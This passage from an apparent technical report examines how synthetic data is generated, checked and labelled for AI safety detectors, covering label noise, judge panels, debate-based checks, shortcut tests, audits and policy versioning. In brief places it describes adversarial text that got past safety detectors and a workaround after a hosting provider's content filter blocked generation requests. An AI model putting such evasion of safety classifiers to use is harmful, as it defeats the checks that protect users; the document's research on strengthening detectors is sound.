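Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries. The first detector did barely better than one that never flags anything. Other weaknesses in the data could have caused the poor result, but the improvement from more realistic text fits the explanation. The team's detector for prompt injection (instructions meant to hijack a chatbot) also improved, from 0.86 to 0.92.

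### When fixing one language problem creates another

HaloGuard's multilingual data went wrong several times, partly because of attempts to fix it. When trained on English data, the detector missed many more harmful prompts after they were translated. An early design therefore added translations of the harmful prompts but not of the harmless ones. Non-Latin script then appeared mainly in harmful examples, so the detector learned to treat the script itself as a sign of harm. It rated a Chinese remark about the nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. This could happen even if every label was correct, because the fault was in the mix of examples.

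The team then translated harmless prompts too. Without limits on how many, translated safe examples reached 65.6% of the pool, and the detector caught fewer harmful prompts on English tests. The evidence for this drop is thin, because *HaloGuard 1.0* calls the figure a loose observation and doesn't report how far recall fell. A drop is plausible, though, because the Qwen team had also found that extra safe examples make a detector more permissive. Limiting each language's contribution brought the share of translated safe examples down to 44.7%.

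The finished detector's false positive rate on PolyGuardPrompts varies widely between language groups. The table sets the smaller model's results beside the makeup of its training data:

| Language group | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful share of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 45.4% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 26.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 27.7% |
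| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 30.1% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 28.7% |

The team concludes that it has only partly removed the script shortcut. It compares these rates with the detector's 4.3% false positive rate on English benchmarks, which are different tests. On this test, the detector flags 22.1% of safe English prompts, about the same as for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic, so script alone no longer seems to be the main problem. The two worst results, for Indic and Southeast Asian languages, cover only Hindi and Thai, respectively.

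The team blames a shortage of harmful examples in these two groups. This doesn't fit its own figures, in which the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data has an even smaller harmful share. A shortage would also be more likely to make a detector miss harm than flag safe prompts. The cause is still unknown, but it is worth checking whether harmful prompts lost their force when translated into Hindi and Thai. Softened prompts that kept their harmful labels would teach a detector to flag safe ones.

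### How much wrong labels can cost

A short calculation shows how far a detector's true error can be from its test score. Let *e* be the share of examples on which the detector disagrees with the generator's label, and let *m* be the share on which that label breaks the policy. If the detector gives the wrong answer under the policy, either it disagreed with the generator's label or the label was wrong. So:

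true error ≤ *e* + *m*

With only two possible labels, the two kinds of error can also cancel. If the generator's label is wrong and the detector disagrees with it, the detector is right. Let *b* be the share of examples on which both happen. Then:

true error = *e* + *m* − 2*b*

Because *b* can't be larger than either *e* or *m*, the true error is at least the difference between them. Suppose the detector disagrees with 2% of the labels and 10% of the labels break the policy. In a test of 1,000 examples, that means 20 disagreements and 100 wrong labels:

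| Where the 20 disagreements fall | Detector's mistakes under the policy | True error |
|---|---|---|
| All on correctly labelled examples | 120 | 12% |
| 18 on correct labels, 2 on wrong ones | 116 | 11.6% |
| All on wrongly labelled examples | 80 | 8% |

The true error is between 8% and 12%, but a test that uses the generator's labels reports 2% in every case. Holding the test examples out of training doesn't help, because the same generator labelled them and made the same mistakes.

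These limits apply only to text that resembles the dataset. Suppose 10% of real traffic does not, and the detector misclassifies all of it. The overall error rate could then be as high as 20.8%, which is 10.8% from the traffic that resembles the dataset (12% of 90%) plus 10% from the rest.

An average also doesn't show where the mistakes are. If the 10% of labels that are wrong are all on questions about drug doses, the detector may get nearly every dose question wrong while being almost perfect on other topics.

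### Why random errors partly cancel

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably between texts, from systematic errors, which push labels in a consistent direction. The difference matters because a detector learns from many similar examples.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, including 1,000 questions about drug doses that the policy allows. The generator gets 1,000 labels wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 900 of the dose questions still have the correct label, and the detector can learn from the majority. If the mistakes are systematic and all fall on the dose questions, the detector has no correct examples of them to learn from. An idealised detector that learns the most common label for each kind of question would get these results:

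| | Random mistakes | All mistakes on dose questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 10% | 10% |
| Error against the generator's labels | 10% | 0% |
| Error against the policy | 0% | 10% |

A test with the generator's labels would rank these detectors in the wrong order. More data of the same kind would not fix the systematic error, because the generator would mislabel the new dose questions too.

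Experiments support the idea that the majority label matters. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with 20 unreliable labels for every reliable one. The networks performed well, even when some mistakes were more common than others, as long as the correct label was still slightly more common than any other. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives a mathematical guarantee for the simplest kind of random error and leaves less uniform errors to future work.

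In practice, random errors only partly cancel out. A rare violation may have just a few examples, so the majority may be unreliable. With three examples and a 10% chance of error on each, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single example. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, reports that some methods for handling wrong labels do considerably worse when the errors depend on the content of the example.

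Language models' mistakes often depend on content. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared labels from a Llama model with randomly corrupted labels. The overall error rates were similar, but the model's mistakes reflected relationships between the categories.

Classifiers can then learn these mistakes. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) used language models to label four datasets, one of them about toxic text, and trained small classifiers on the results. Both the models and the classifiers did poorly on the rarer categories, which is a bad sign for safety detectors because forbidden text is usually the rare category. Extra training data also stopped helping sooner than it did with reliable labels.

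Some evidence suggests that a capable model can avoid copying its teacher's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the strongest students copied fewer of the labels' mistakes than smaller students did. The results also depended on both the number and the pattern of the mistakes. Unlike these students, detectors are usually smaller than the models that generate their data.

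### Does "model collapse" apply?

A common worry about synthetic data is model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) credits the term to Shumailov and colleagues, who described what happens when each new model trains on text from earlier models. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and later models' output gradually becomes less like the original data.

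Rare kinds of violation can disappear from synthetic data partly by chance. Suppose one kind makes up 0.1% of the original data, and a model is trained on a random sample of 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that the sample contains none. A model trained only on that sample would not learn to produce this kind of violation, so the next model's training data would lack it too.

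For most of the detectors described so far, a large model generates the examples in a single round and a smaller detector trains on them, so there is no such loop. The data may still lack variety, which *BARRED* calls "model collapse", but a single round doesn't produce the growing losses that Shumailov and colleagues described. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) warns that researchers use the term in different ways, so their claims can be hard to compare.

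A developer could create a loop by using each detector to choose the next one's training data. If IBM trained a new detector on the prompts that passed Granite Guardian's filter, used that detector to filter the next batch and kept repeating this, the violations that Granite Guardian missed would stay out of the training data. Baracaldo and colleagues don't describe doing this, but a developer could easily do it because the latest detector is the obvious choice for a filter.

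Keeping real data in every round limits the damage. Using a statistical model, Seddik and colleagues show that collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone but avoidable if the amount of synthetic data stays below a certain limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* reports that adding synthetic data to the real data, instead of replacing the real data, prevented collapse.

Other research is less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points to evidence that a model trained on real data and accumulating synthetic data still ends up worse than one trained on real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, though it too recommends keeping enough real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, which suggests that repeated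 training on generated data would do more damage if the generator had a systematic bias than if its errors were random.

This research is about models that generate content, where real data preserves the variety of the original data. A detector also needs correct labels. Real prompts can restore rare topics and natural phrasing, but if the same generator labels them, its errors in applying the policy will remain. To correct those errors as well, the developer needs real prompts labeled by people who know the policy.

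## Checking synthetic examples against the policy

People who know the policy can correct a generator's mistakes, but they can't read a million examples. Developers therefore run automatic checks on the whole dataset and ask people to read a sample. Each check catches only some faults. A filter that removes gibberish will keep a fluent request with the wrong label, and a judge that gets every label right may not detect that the forbidden examples are all longer than the allowed ones.

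*HaloGuard 1.0* groups the checks on HaloGuard's dataset into six "gates". Except for the encoded prompts, the entries in the last column are inferences from how the gates work.

| Gate | What it does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Label check | Compares the label with the prompt's content and category | Mistakes that the checker shares with the generator |
| Boundary check | Rejects or rewrites allowed examples that contain usable instructions | Instructions that the checker doesn't recognise as usable |
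| Refusal check | Removes refusals and disclaimers | Off-topic text that isn't phrased as a refusal |
| Minimum content | Removes empty, malformed or uninformative prompts | Fluent prompts with the wrong label |
| Policy judge | Compares each prompt with the policy file and rewrites those that have drifted | Encoded prompts, which it skips because it can't decode them |
| Audit | Keeps a log of rejected and rewritten prompts, and flags labels that a "teacher" model can't justify | Wrong labels that the teacher can justify |

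Rewriting a faulty prompt saves examples in sparse categories, but the rewritten prompt is new synthetic text and needs the same checks as the original. Encoded prompts are easier to check. A developer can judge each one before encoding it, because the encoding doesn't change the request.

### Rules that ignore the policy

The checks that need the least computation measure properties of the text without comparing it to the policy. To find refusals in any language, the Astroware team converts each translation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with 16 typical refusals. The team drops any translation that scores above 0.72 for similarity. Actual refusals scored between 0.85 and 0.95 and genuine content between 0.40 and 0.61, so the threshold falls in the wide gap between the two ranges.

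Another rule catches translations that get stuck in a loop. It drops a translation if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct, or if any two-word phrase appears at least four times. Translations shorter than eight words are exempt. In a pilot with five languages, the rule caught every looping output the team had seen and raised no false alarms in Tamil, Czech or Greek.

These rules work well for refusals and loops, which have recognisable forms, but a wrong label usually has no such form. A softened translation, for example, is fluent, on topic and not a refusal, so it passes both rules.

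### An existing detector as a filter

A developer can also run the examples through a finished detector and keep those whose labels match its output. This is quick, but the detector may have learned a different standard in training from the developer's.

*NodeSyn* (2026), which presents a method for generating test prompts, shows how far these standards can differ. Three detectors flagged 0.19%, 4.16% and 0.56% of the same set of synthetic queries about self-harm, each paired with a chatbot's answer. A developer who started with 10,000 such pairs and kept only the flagged ones as forbidden examples would have 19, 416 or 56, depending on the detector.

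Filtering is especially likely to remove disguised prompts by mistake. Kang and colleagues took forbidden examples that five detectors had all flagged correctly and added text designed to fool the detectors. More than 60% of the altered examples got past two of the detectors, and over 90% got past the 5-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian. IBM filters its generated prompts with a Granite Guardian model, so few disguised prompts would remain if that model has the same weakness. Filtering prompts before disguising them would avoid the problem.

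The company that hosts the generator sometimes applies its own content filter. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety detector, tried to use a GPT-5 model on Microsoft's Azure service to generate prompts phrased as commands, such as "Devise a strategy...". Azure's filter let through only 14 of 200 requests. The paper then used templates that combine verbs, targets, actions and contexts, and added 1,294 of the resulting prompts to the training data. No model had to approve the labels, but the prompts all have the same grammatical structure, which can cause a different problem.

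### A judge that reads the policy

A judge is a language model that receives the policy and the example and decides which label the policy requires. Unlike an off-the-shelf detector, it doesn't have to rely on a standard learned from other data. It can still misread the policy, and how much this harms the dataset depends on whether the judge makes the same mistakes as the generator.

Let *m* be the share of examples with wrong labels, *r* the share of those that the judge rejects, and *f* the share of correctly labelled examples that it rejects by mistake. Among the examples that remain:

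share of wrong labels = *m*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*m*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. One judge makes mostly different mistakes from the generator and rejects 80% of the wrong labels. Another makes mostly the same mistakes as the generator and rejects only 20% of the wrong labels. Both judges reject 10% of the correct labels.

| | Different mistakes | Shared mistakes |
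|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Correct labels rejected | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Examples kept | 760 | 880 |
| Wrong labels among those kept | 40 | 160 |
| Remaining error | 5.3% | 18.2% |

The worse judge keeps more examples, so a developer who looked only at the acceptance rate might think it had found cleaner data. To tell cleaner data from a worse judge, the developer needs a set of examples labelled by people, including some that are deliberately mislabelled. The developer can then estimate *r* and *f* from the judge's verdicts on that set.

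The 80 correct examples that each judge rejects also matter, because they are unlikely to be random. If 100 of the 800 correct examples were boundary cases and 60 of the 80 rejected examples were among them, the dataset would lose 60% of its boundary cases but only 3% of its easy ones.

Ilin and colleagues had several models vote on each example. They removed an example labelled unsafe if the models didn't recognise the violation, but removed one labelled safe only if the models disagreed with confidence above a threshold. This tends to remove violations that are hard to recognise, and it leaves in some that are wrongly labelled safe. Both effects make the detector more likely to let forbidden text through.

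### The checker that rejected accurate translations

The Astroware team uses a second model to check whether each translated harmful prompt has been softened from its English original. The pipeline drops a translation only if the model explicitly rejects it. Even with this seemingly lenient rule, in a pilot on Amharic the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that the refusal check and a manual review had found accurate.

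At that rate, the filter would have removed about 97% of the valid harmful examples in Amharic and none of the harmless ones, because harmless translations don't go through this check. If the two groups started out equal in size, the training data would have contained about 30 harmless Amharic prompts for every harmful one. The detector could have learned to treat Amharic as a sign of safety, the reverse of the shortcut an earlier version learned about Chinese.

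The team switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. This was better than keeping a filter that rejected almost everything, but the remaining checks catch a softened request in those languages only if it looks like a refusal or a loop. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a pilot only for Amharic, so the checker may have been more useful for Hausa and Yoruba, which usually use the Latin alphabet. A native speaker's review of a sample in each language would help fill the gap.

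Leaving harmless translations unchecked also carries some risk, because translation can make a request more severe. The team's reasoning that a harmless request stays harmless applies only when translation softens it.

### Why nine judges may count as two

How much it helps to add more judges depends on whether they mislabel the same examples. Suppose two judges each mislabel 10% of a dataset with binary labels. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the examples, and only 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong. If they make identical mistakes, they agree on every example, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

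Many pipelines assume a label is correct if two or more sources agree on it. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a detector built from 1.9 million public examples that a language model relabelled. If the new label matched the old one, the example was accepted without further checks, so any mistake common to both labels would have stayed in the data. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) calls its synthetic test set a "gold standard" because at least two of three models agreed with each label. Mo and colleagues were stricter with GuardZoo and required all three of their models to agree.

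Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such panels provide. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong if it differed from the most common human answer. The number of effective votes is:

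effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

*k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every judge fails on the same items. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 2.18 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge did better than the panel.

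Safety examples may be easier to label than these items, which Kohli chose to include many cases that people disagreed about. But people also disagree about boundary cases in safety labeling, and those are the examples for which developers most want a second opinion. When Kohli tested the panel on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers, it again provided about two effective votes.

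Using judges from different companies helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By Kohli's formula, two judges from the same family are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families to 1.5. The full panel of 21 was equivalent to about 2.6, though in this study it outperformed every individual judge. *SynthAVE* concludes that adding a new model family helps more than adding a new prompt.

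### BARRED: a debate about each label

The method in *BARRED* has the judges argue before they decide. A developer supplies a description of the policy and a few unlabelled examples. A model identifies ways in which cases can vary, and the method then works as follows:

1. The generator writes a boundary case with a particular target label.
2. An advocate defends that label.
3. Two judges evaluate the example separately. One has instructions to be lenient towards borderline cases of the thing it is looking for, so as to miss as few as possible, and the other has instructions to be strict.
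4. If they don't all agree, the judges read the other agents' reasons and decide again. The debate has at most two rounds.
5. If both judges end up supporting the target label, the example goes into the dataset. Otherwise, the generator receives the objections and tries again.

One example was meant to show a conversation that doesn't disclose anyone's location, but the generator wrote a reply giving the coordinates of three named technicians. Both judges flagged the reply, and the revised version gave the coordinates of service centres instead. Without the check, a privacy detector would have learned to allow an obvious violation.

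Other revisions make an example easier. For a health policy, the generator wrote a description of three kinds of eye infection and their symptoms, with the label "not health advice". One judge objected that the symptoms could influence a reader's decisions, so the new version named the infections but left out the symptoms. A policy has to specify whether a list of symptoms counts as advice, and the revised example can no longer be used to train the detector on that distinction.

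The researchers generated 1,000 training examples for each of four tasks: spotting repetition, protecting privacy, recognising health advice and checking an AI agent's plans. They fine-tuned small models on these examples and tested them on both human-labelled and synthetic examples. On all four tasks, the fine-tuned models beat the general language models they were compared with, including GPT-5-mini, which had generated and judged the training data. A model with 3 billion parameters also beat gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion, on every test. For health advice, the 20 starting examples came from the same benchmark as the 200 test examples, so the generator could imitate the test's style. This gave the fine-tuned models some advantage over a detector that had only the policy.

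A separate experiment compared ways of checking the data. The scores are accuracy:

| Method | Human-labelled test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| No check | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| One model revises its own examples | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The results table and its discussion don't name the task, so the scores may come from one task or several. The 27-point gain on the human-labelled test is still large. Random mistakes partly cancel out in training, so a score as low as 0.58 suggests that many of the generator's mistakes followed a pattern.

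Self-revision did slightly worse than no check, though a five-point gap on 200 test examples could easily be due to chance. The researchers think a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgement. A paper on revision and debate, *one axis no brake*, explains more generally that revision does harm when the original answer was right, so a model needs to recognise its correct answers, which models do only imperfectly.

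The experiment doesn't test a single separate judge, so a developer can't tell whether the debate between agents is needed or whether a second reading of the policy would do nearly as well with less compute. Debate both removes bad examples and replaces them with better ones, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

The synthetic test made the detector look much better than it was. Its error rate was 1% on synthetic examples and 15% on those labelled by people.

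### What a debate can miss

All the agents in BARRED run on GPT-5-mini. The judges have different instructions, but the results in *SynthAVE* suggest that varying the instructions adds little independence. If GPT-5-mini misunderstands a rule, the generator, advocate and judges may all agree on the wrong label. In the multiple-choice experiments in *one axis no brake*, when most agents started with the same wrong answer, debate led the group to agree on it confidently.

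The format also favours the target label. The advocate always supports it, so when the two judges split, the one who rejects the label is outnumbered two to one. In one published debate about an explanation of how vaccine ingredients work, the lenient judge first classified the text as health advice, then changed its verdict, noting that "both other agents" had argued the opposite. The final label looks right, but the same pressure could lead a judge to drop a valid objection.

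*When does debate help a weak judge?* distinguishes "consultancy", in which a judge hears only the side defending an answer, from debate, in which a critic independently decides whether to agree. BARRED's advocate is a consultant in this sense, so any criticism has to come from the judges. Using a judge from another company, or adding a critic with no assigned side, would make the check more independent.

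The researchers also have a commercial interest in the method. Product Hunt's *Plurai* page advertises their company's custom detectors as "built on published research (BARRED)" and promises a working model in minutes with no labelled data. Developers may not need labelled data to train such a detector, but they would need it to find the gap between 0.99 and 0.85.

### Checking realism is a separate job

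JPMorgan's *Fence* gives a model one generated query and one real one. The model judges which is which and explains its choice, and another model uses the explanations to improve the generator's prompt. No step in the pipeline checks whether a query breaks the policy, so a query wrongly labeled "unsafe" can pass if it sounds like something a bank customer would write.

Pushing the generator to make its queries look real could even introduce wrong labels. All the real queries were safe, so the generator could easily imitate them by writing safe queries too. Examples meant to be off-topic might then drift back on topic but still be labeled "unsafe".

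The team kept the check's original prompt fixed because an optimiser had turned the check into one for harm. The prompt tells the model to consider only language and coherence and to ignore whether the content fits the application. A more thorough solution would include real unsafe queries and synthetic safe ones, so that harmfulness no longer indicates which text is synthetic. Developers without real violations could at least generate some safe queries.

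### Testing for shortcuts

A person could spot a wrong label or unrealistic text in a single example, but would have to look across many examples to spot a shortcut. Each of Baszta's template prompts may be a good example of a violation, but if the training data has few harmless commands, the detector can learn to flag text because it is phrased as a command.

Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, propose a test for this. They work on sorting Portuguese court documents at the software company Softplan, but the test would suit safety data equally well:

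1. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from surface features alone, such as length or the presence of a phrase.
2. Shuffle the labels many times and repeat the training, to find out how well the classifier can do by luck.
3. If it does better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, the surface features give the label away.
4. Add an obvious shortcut on purpose and confirm that the test detects it.

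Suppose half of the prompts in a dataset are forbidden, and a classifier given only their length labels 58% of them correctly. If it scores between 47% and 53% with shuffled labels, length is a shortcut. The fourth step guards against a test that passes every dataset because it is too weak to detect shortcuts.

Some surface features legitimately affect the label. In the court data, a document doesn't concern the institution if the institution isn't a party to the case, so a classifier may use party status to decide whether the document concerns the institution. Antunes and colleagues allow such features for specific labels only. They then check that, among the examples with the feature, the label can be predicted from the full text but not from other surface details. In a policy on alcohol and minors, the user's stated age should be treated the same way.

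The test can find only the shortcuts that a developer thinks to include. Testing for length, language, script, source and common words would be a reasonable start for safety data, and would have exposed several of the faults in HaloGuard's early data. The test also doesn't check whether labels are correct, so a dataset could pass with every label reversed.

Antunes and colleagues safeguard labels differently. Code chooses the facts of each case, such as the document type and deadline, and works out the label from written rules before any text exists. The text then has to express those facts. This removes mistakes in applying the rules, but the text may still fail to express the facts correctly. This method would suit a rule such as "never state a price above the approved limit" better than one that depends on a user's intent.

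### How much a human audit can establish

Reading a random sample is the most direct way to estimate how many wrong labels remain. If a reviewer reads 300 random examples and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 examples would be about 5% (0.99^300).

The result is weak evidence about small categories. If questions about drug doses make up 1% of the dataset, the sample will contain about three of them. Even if 63% of the labels on dose questions were wrong, all three sampled labels would be correct about 5% of the time.

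To estimate the error rate in one category, a reviewer has to sample that category separately. If the reviewer finds no errors in 59 examples, they can conclude, at the same level of confidence, that the category's error rate is at most about 5%. Checking all 490 of HaloGuard's categories this way would mean reading 28,910 examples, or 2.3% of the dataset. At one example a minute, that would take about 480 hours, which is a lot but not unreasonable for a detector that many companies might use. A smaller team could start with the categories where a mistake would do the most harm.

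These limits assume that the reviewers are always right, but annotators often disagree about borderline examples. If reviewers notice only 80% of wrong labels, the 1% limit rises to about 1.25%. If they misread the policy in a way that matches the generator's errors, reviewing more examples will not reveal those errors.

Errors also tend to be more common in the hardest examples. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates conversations for testing judges, used a human audit that found few bad labels overall but more among the most difficult items. A model trained on the easiest group scored more than twice as high on clean examples as one trained on the hardest. The benchmark leaves out the hardest 5%. That is sensible for ranking judges, but a detector needs difficult examples near the policy boundary, so its developer would do better to have people relabel them.

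The choice of labels to check also matters. For *ATBench* (2026), a test set of AI agents' actions, five graduate students who work on agent safety reviewed every example that had passed the automatic filters. They changed only five verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", but they corrected 165 of the detailed labels, such as the source of the risk or the kind of harm. An audit of the verdicts alone would have found almost no errors. A company that sends self-harm cases to one team and fraud cases to another also needs the detailed labels to be right.

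In the groups of similar health texts that Cheng and colleagues used, one human label covered many texts. A single decision, right or wrong, can label hundreds of texts this way, and two similar sentences may fall on opposite sides of the rule on health advice. An audit of labels made this way should therefore include texts that nobody has read.

Reviewers should also read a sample of the examples the filters removed. If a checker has deleted nearly every good example in Amharic, an audit of the finished dataset can't reveal it, because the remaining examples may all have the right labels.

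## When the policy changes and the data does not

A label that was correct when someone assigned it can become outdated when the policy changes.

A new law can change what a policy forbids. If a country raises its drinking age from 18 to 21, a 19-year-old's question about where to buy beer becomes forbidden under a policy like IBM's on alcohol and minors. A new product can also change the policy, since a bank that starts selling insurance will want its assistant to answer questions that its detector learned to flag as off-topic. Or a company may change its mind about a rule, perhaps after customers complain that it is too strict.

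### A change that the average hides

Suppose a health company has 100,000 labelled prompts, 5,000 of them about medicine doses. Its policy forbids questions about maximum doses. The company then hires pharmacists to check its assistant's answers and starts allowing these questions about medicines sold without a prescription. The revision reverses 1,500 labels, which is 1.5% of the dataset but 30% of the prompts about doses.

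Suppose also that the company's detector agrees with 95% of the old labels in every part of the dataset. Its accuracy changes like this:

| Prompts | Number | Accuracy under the old policy | Accuracy under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 95% | 93.7% |
| Dose questions | 5,000 | 95% | 68% |
| Maximum doses without a prescription | 1,500 | 95% | 5% |

The detector now gets nearly every affected question wrong, but its overall score falls by only 1.3 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. If nobody updates the test labels, the score stays at 95%. A retrained detector that followed the new rule would score lower on the old labels, so the company might reject it.

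Adding new examples doesn't fix this if the old ones stay in the training data. With 500 new examples and 1,500 old ones, three-quarters of the labels on these questions are still wrong, and the detector will probably learn the old rule.

The affected examples can also be hard to find when a rule becomes stricter, because they are among the allowed examples, which often have no category. For instance, the models that relabelled GuardZoo for Mo and colleagues named a category only when they labelled a text unsafe. The search is easier here because the company relaxed a rule, so the affected examples all have a "forbidden" label and probably a category. It is also easier with data generated from a policy, because the developer knows which rule each allowed example was meant to test.

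### Recording which policy produced which data

The first remedy is to record the policy version behind every label, so that a developer can correct only the labels affected by a change. Baracaldo and colleagues made versioning a requirement of IBM's policy format. They report that IBM Research needed it to pass an audit of its process for developing Granite models against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Versioning also helped the team track which definitions had produced which datasets, and this is the benefit that matters for training data. The audit requirement isn't evidence that versioning makes detectors more accurate.

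Each file in this format has a `policy_version` field, but the documentation defines it as the version of the schema, meaning the file's layout. A developer who followed that definition could rewrite every rule and leave the field at "v1.0". The field also covers a whole group of risks, so it can't show which rule changed. It would be safer for each example to include the rule's ID, the version of the rule's wording and the source of the label.

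With that record, an update could work as follows:

1. Compare the two versions of the policy and list the rules that differ.
2. Retrieve every example made under those rules, and search the rest of the dataset for similar texts.
3. Relabel them under the new version, and keep the old labels in an archive.
4. Generate new examples near the new boundary.
5. Retrain the detector and test the affected category separately.

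At one example a minute, reviewing the 5,000 dose questions would take about 83 hours, compared with 1,667 for the whole dataset. Reviewing only those questions also avoids unwanted changes to the other labels. When Avinash and colleagues had a model review a whole dataset, it changed about a fifth of the labels, and some of those changes may have reflected the model's own standard.

The fourth step is necessary because relabelling corrects the labels on old examples but doesn't change their content. Questions that tested the old boundary may be easy cases under the new policy, which could leave few examples of the distinction the detector now has to learn.

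Developers can't skip the review by using a table to convert old categories into new ones, because a table can't identify the 1,500 dose questions whose labels need to change. Mo and colleagues relabelled everything because they found that direct mapping "introduces mismatch and noise".

Somebody also has to decide when the policy should change. *SafeVision* (2025), which describes a detector for images, gives the policy, dataset and model matching version numbers and updates them together to keep them consistent. But if the detector's mistakes involve content that the policy doesn't define, GPT-4o updates the policy, so a language model helps decide what the company forbids. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a more cautious process for a detector for AI agents. New attacks and classification errors can prompt an investigation, but they never change the active policy automatically. A separate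 program proposes changes to a draft, and the developers test the draft on examples that weren't used in the proposal.

### What OpenAI did with its 2022 labels

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on the moderation dataset it had published in 2022. Its policies had changed since then, so the labels were outdated, but it kept them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company used its current policies and adapted one of them to account for the changes. Both versions had an F1 of 82.9 (out of 100).

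Adapting the detector's policy to match the rule that the labellers followed is a sensible way to reuse an old test, because the detector and the labellers then use the same rule. This works only for detectors that take a policy as input, and the score measures how well the detector applies the earlier rule.

Adding a category can also make labels outdated. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a detector that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026 after training it on about 200,000 records. Later versions covered three new kinds of harm, including help with gambling. Old "forbidden" labels remain valid after such a change, but an "allowed" label on a request for help with gambling would now be wrong.

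### Detectors that read the policy

The second remedy is a policy-conditioned detector. When the company edits the policy, the detector should apply the new version to the next prompt without relabelling or retraining, but this depends on whether its training taught it to follow unfamiliar rules. Llama Guard 2, an earlier detector from Meta, accepted custom categories, but one of its developers acknowledged that it could struggle with unusual ones in an online discussion titled *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*. The developer first suggested fine-tuning it on more data, possibly synthetic.

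**gpt-oss-safeguard** comes in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI made it by training its open reasoning models to label text under a policy supplied with the request. In one test, the detector received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger version scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking.

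That score is compatible with much higher accuracy on each policy. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a detector that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or say whether the detector saw them in training, so the result doesn't show how well the detector follows an unfamiliar policy.

The detector reasons in writing before it answers, which makes it slow and expensive to run on all traffic. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal counterpart in the background, so users don't have to wait and the company can still step in if the model finds a violation. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in recent OpenAI launches. The written reasoning can refer to rules that aren't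 in the policy, so a reviewer should check it against the policy.

Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained **DynaGuard** on a mixture of public data and synthetic policies. They wrote roughly 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They then combined these rules into 40,000 policies and used smaller models to write conversations for them. GPT-4o then labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because models judge a single rule more reliably than a long list. In a check of 743 difficult examples, people agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

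The team added 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0. To avoid relabelling them, it wrote simple policies that matched the old labels, such as "Do not print harmful content". But a rule that vague doesn't define "harmful", so the detector has to learn the meaning from the labels, which could teach it to rely less on the policy's wording.

An experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model separates the two kinds of data. The scores are F1, and none of the rules in the DynaBench test appeared in training:

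| Training data | WildGuardMix test | DynaBench test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| 40,000 examples from the safety datasets | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| 40,000 examples with synthetic policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| 80,000 examples, half of each | 74.5 | 71.8 |

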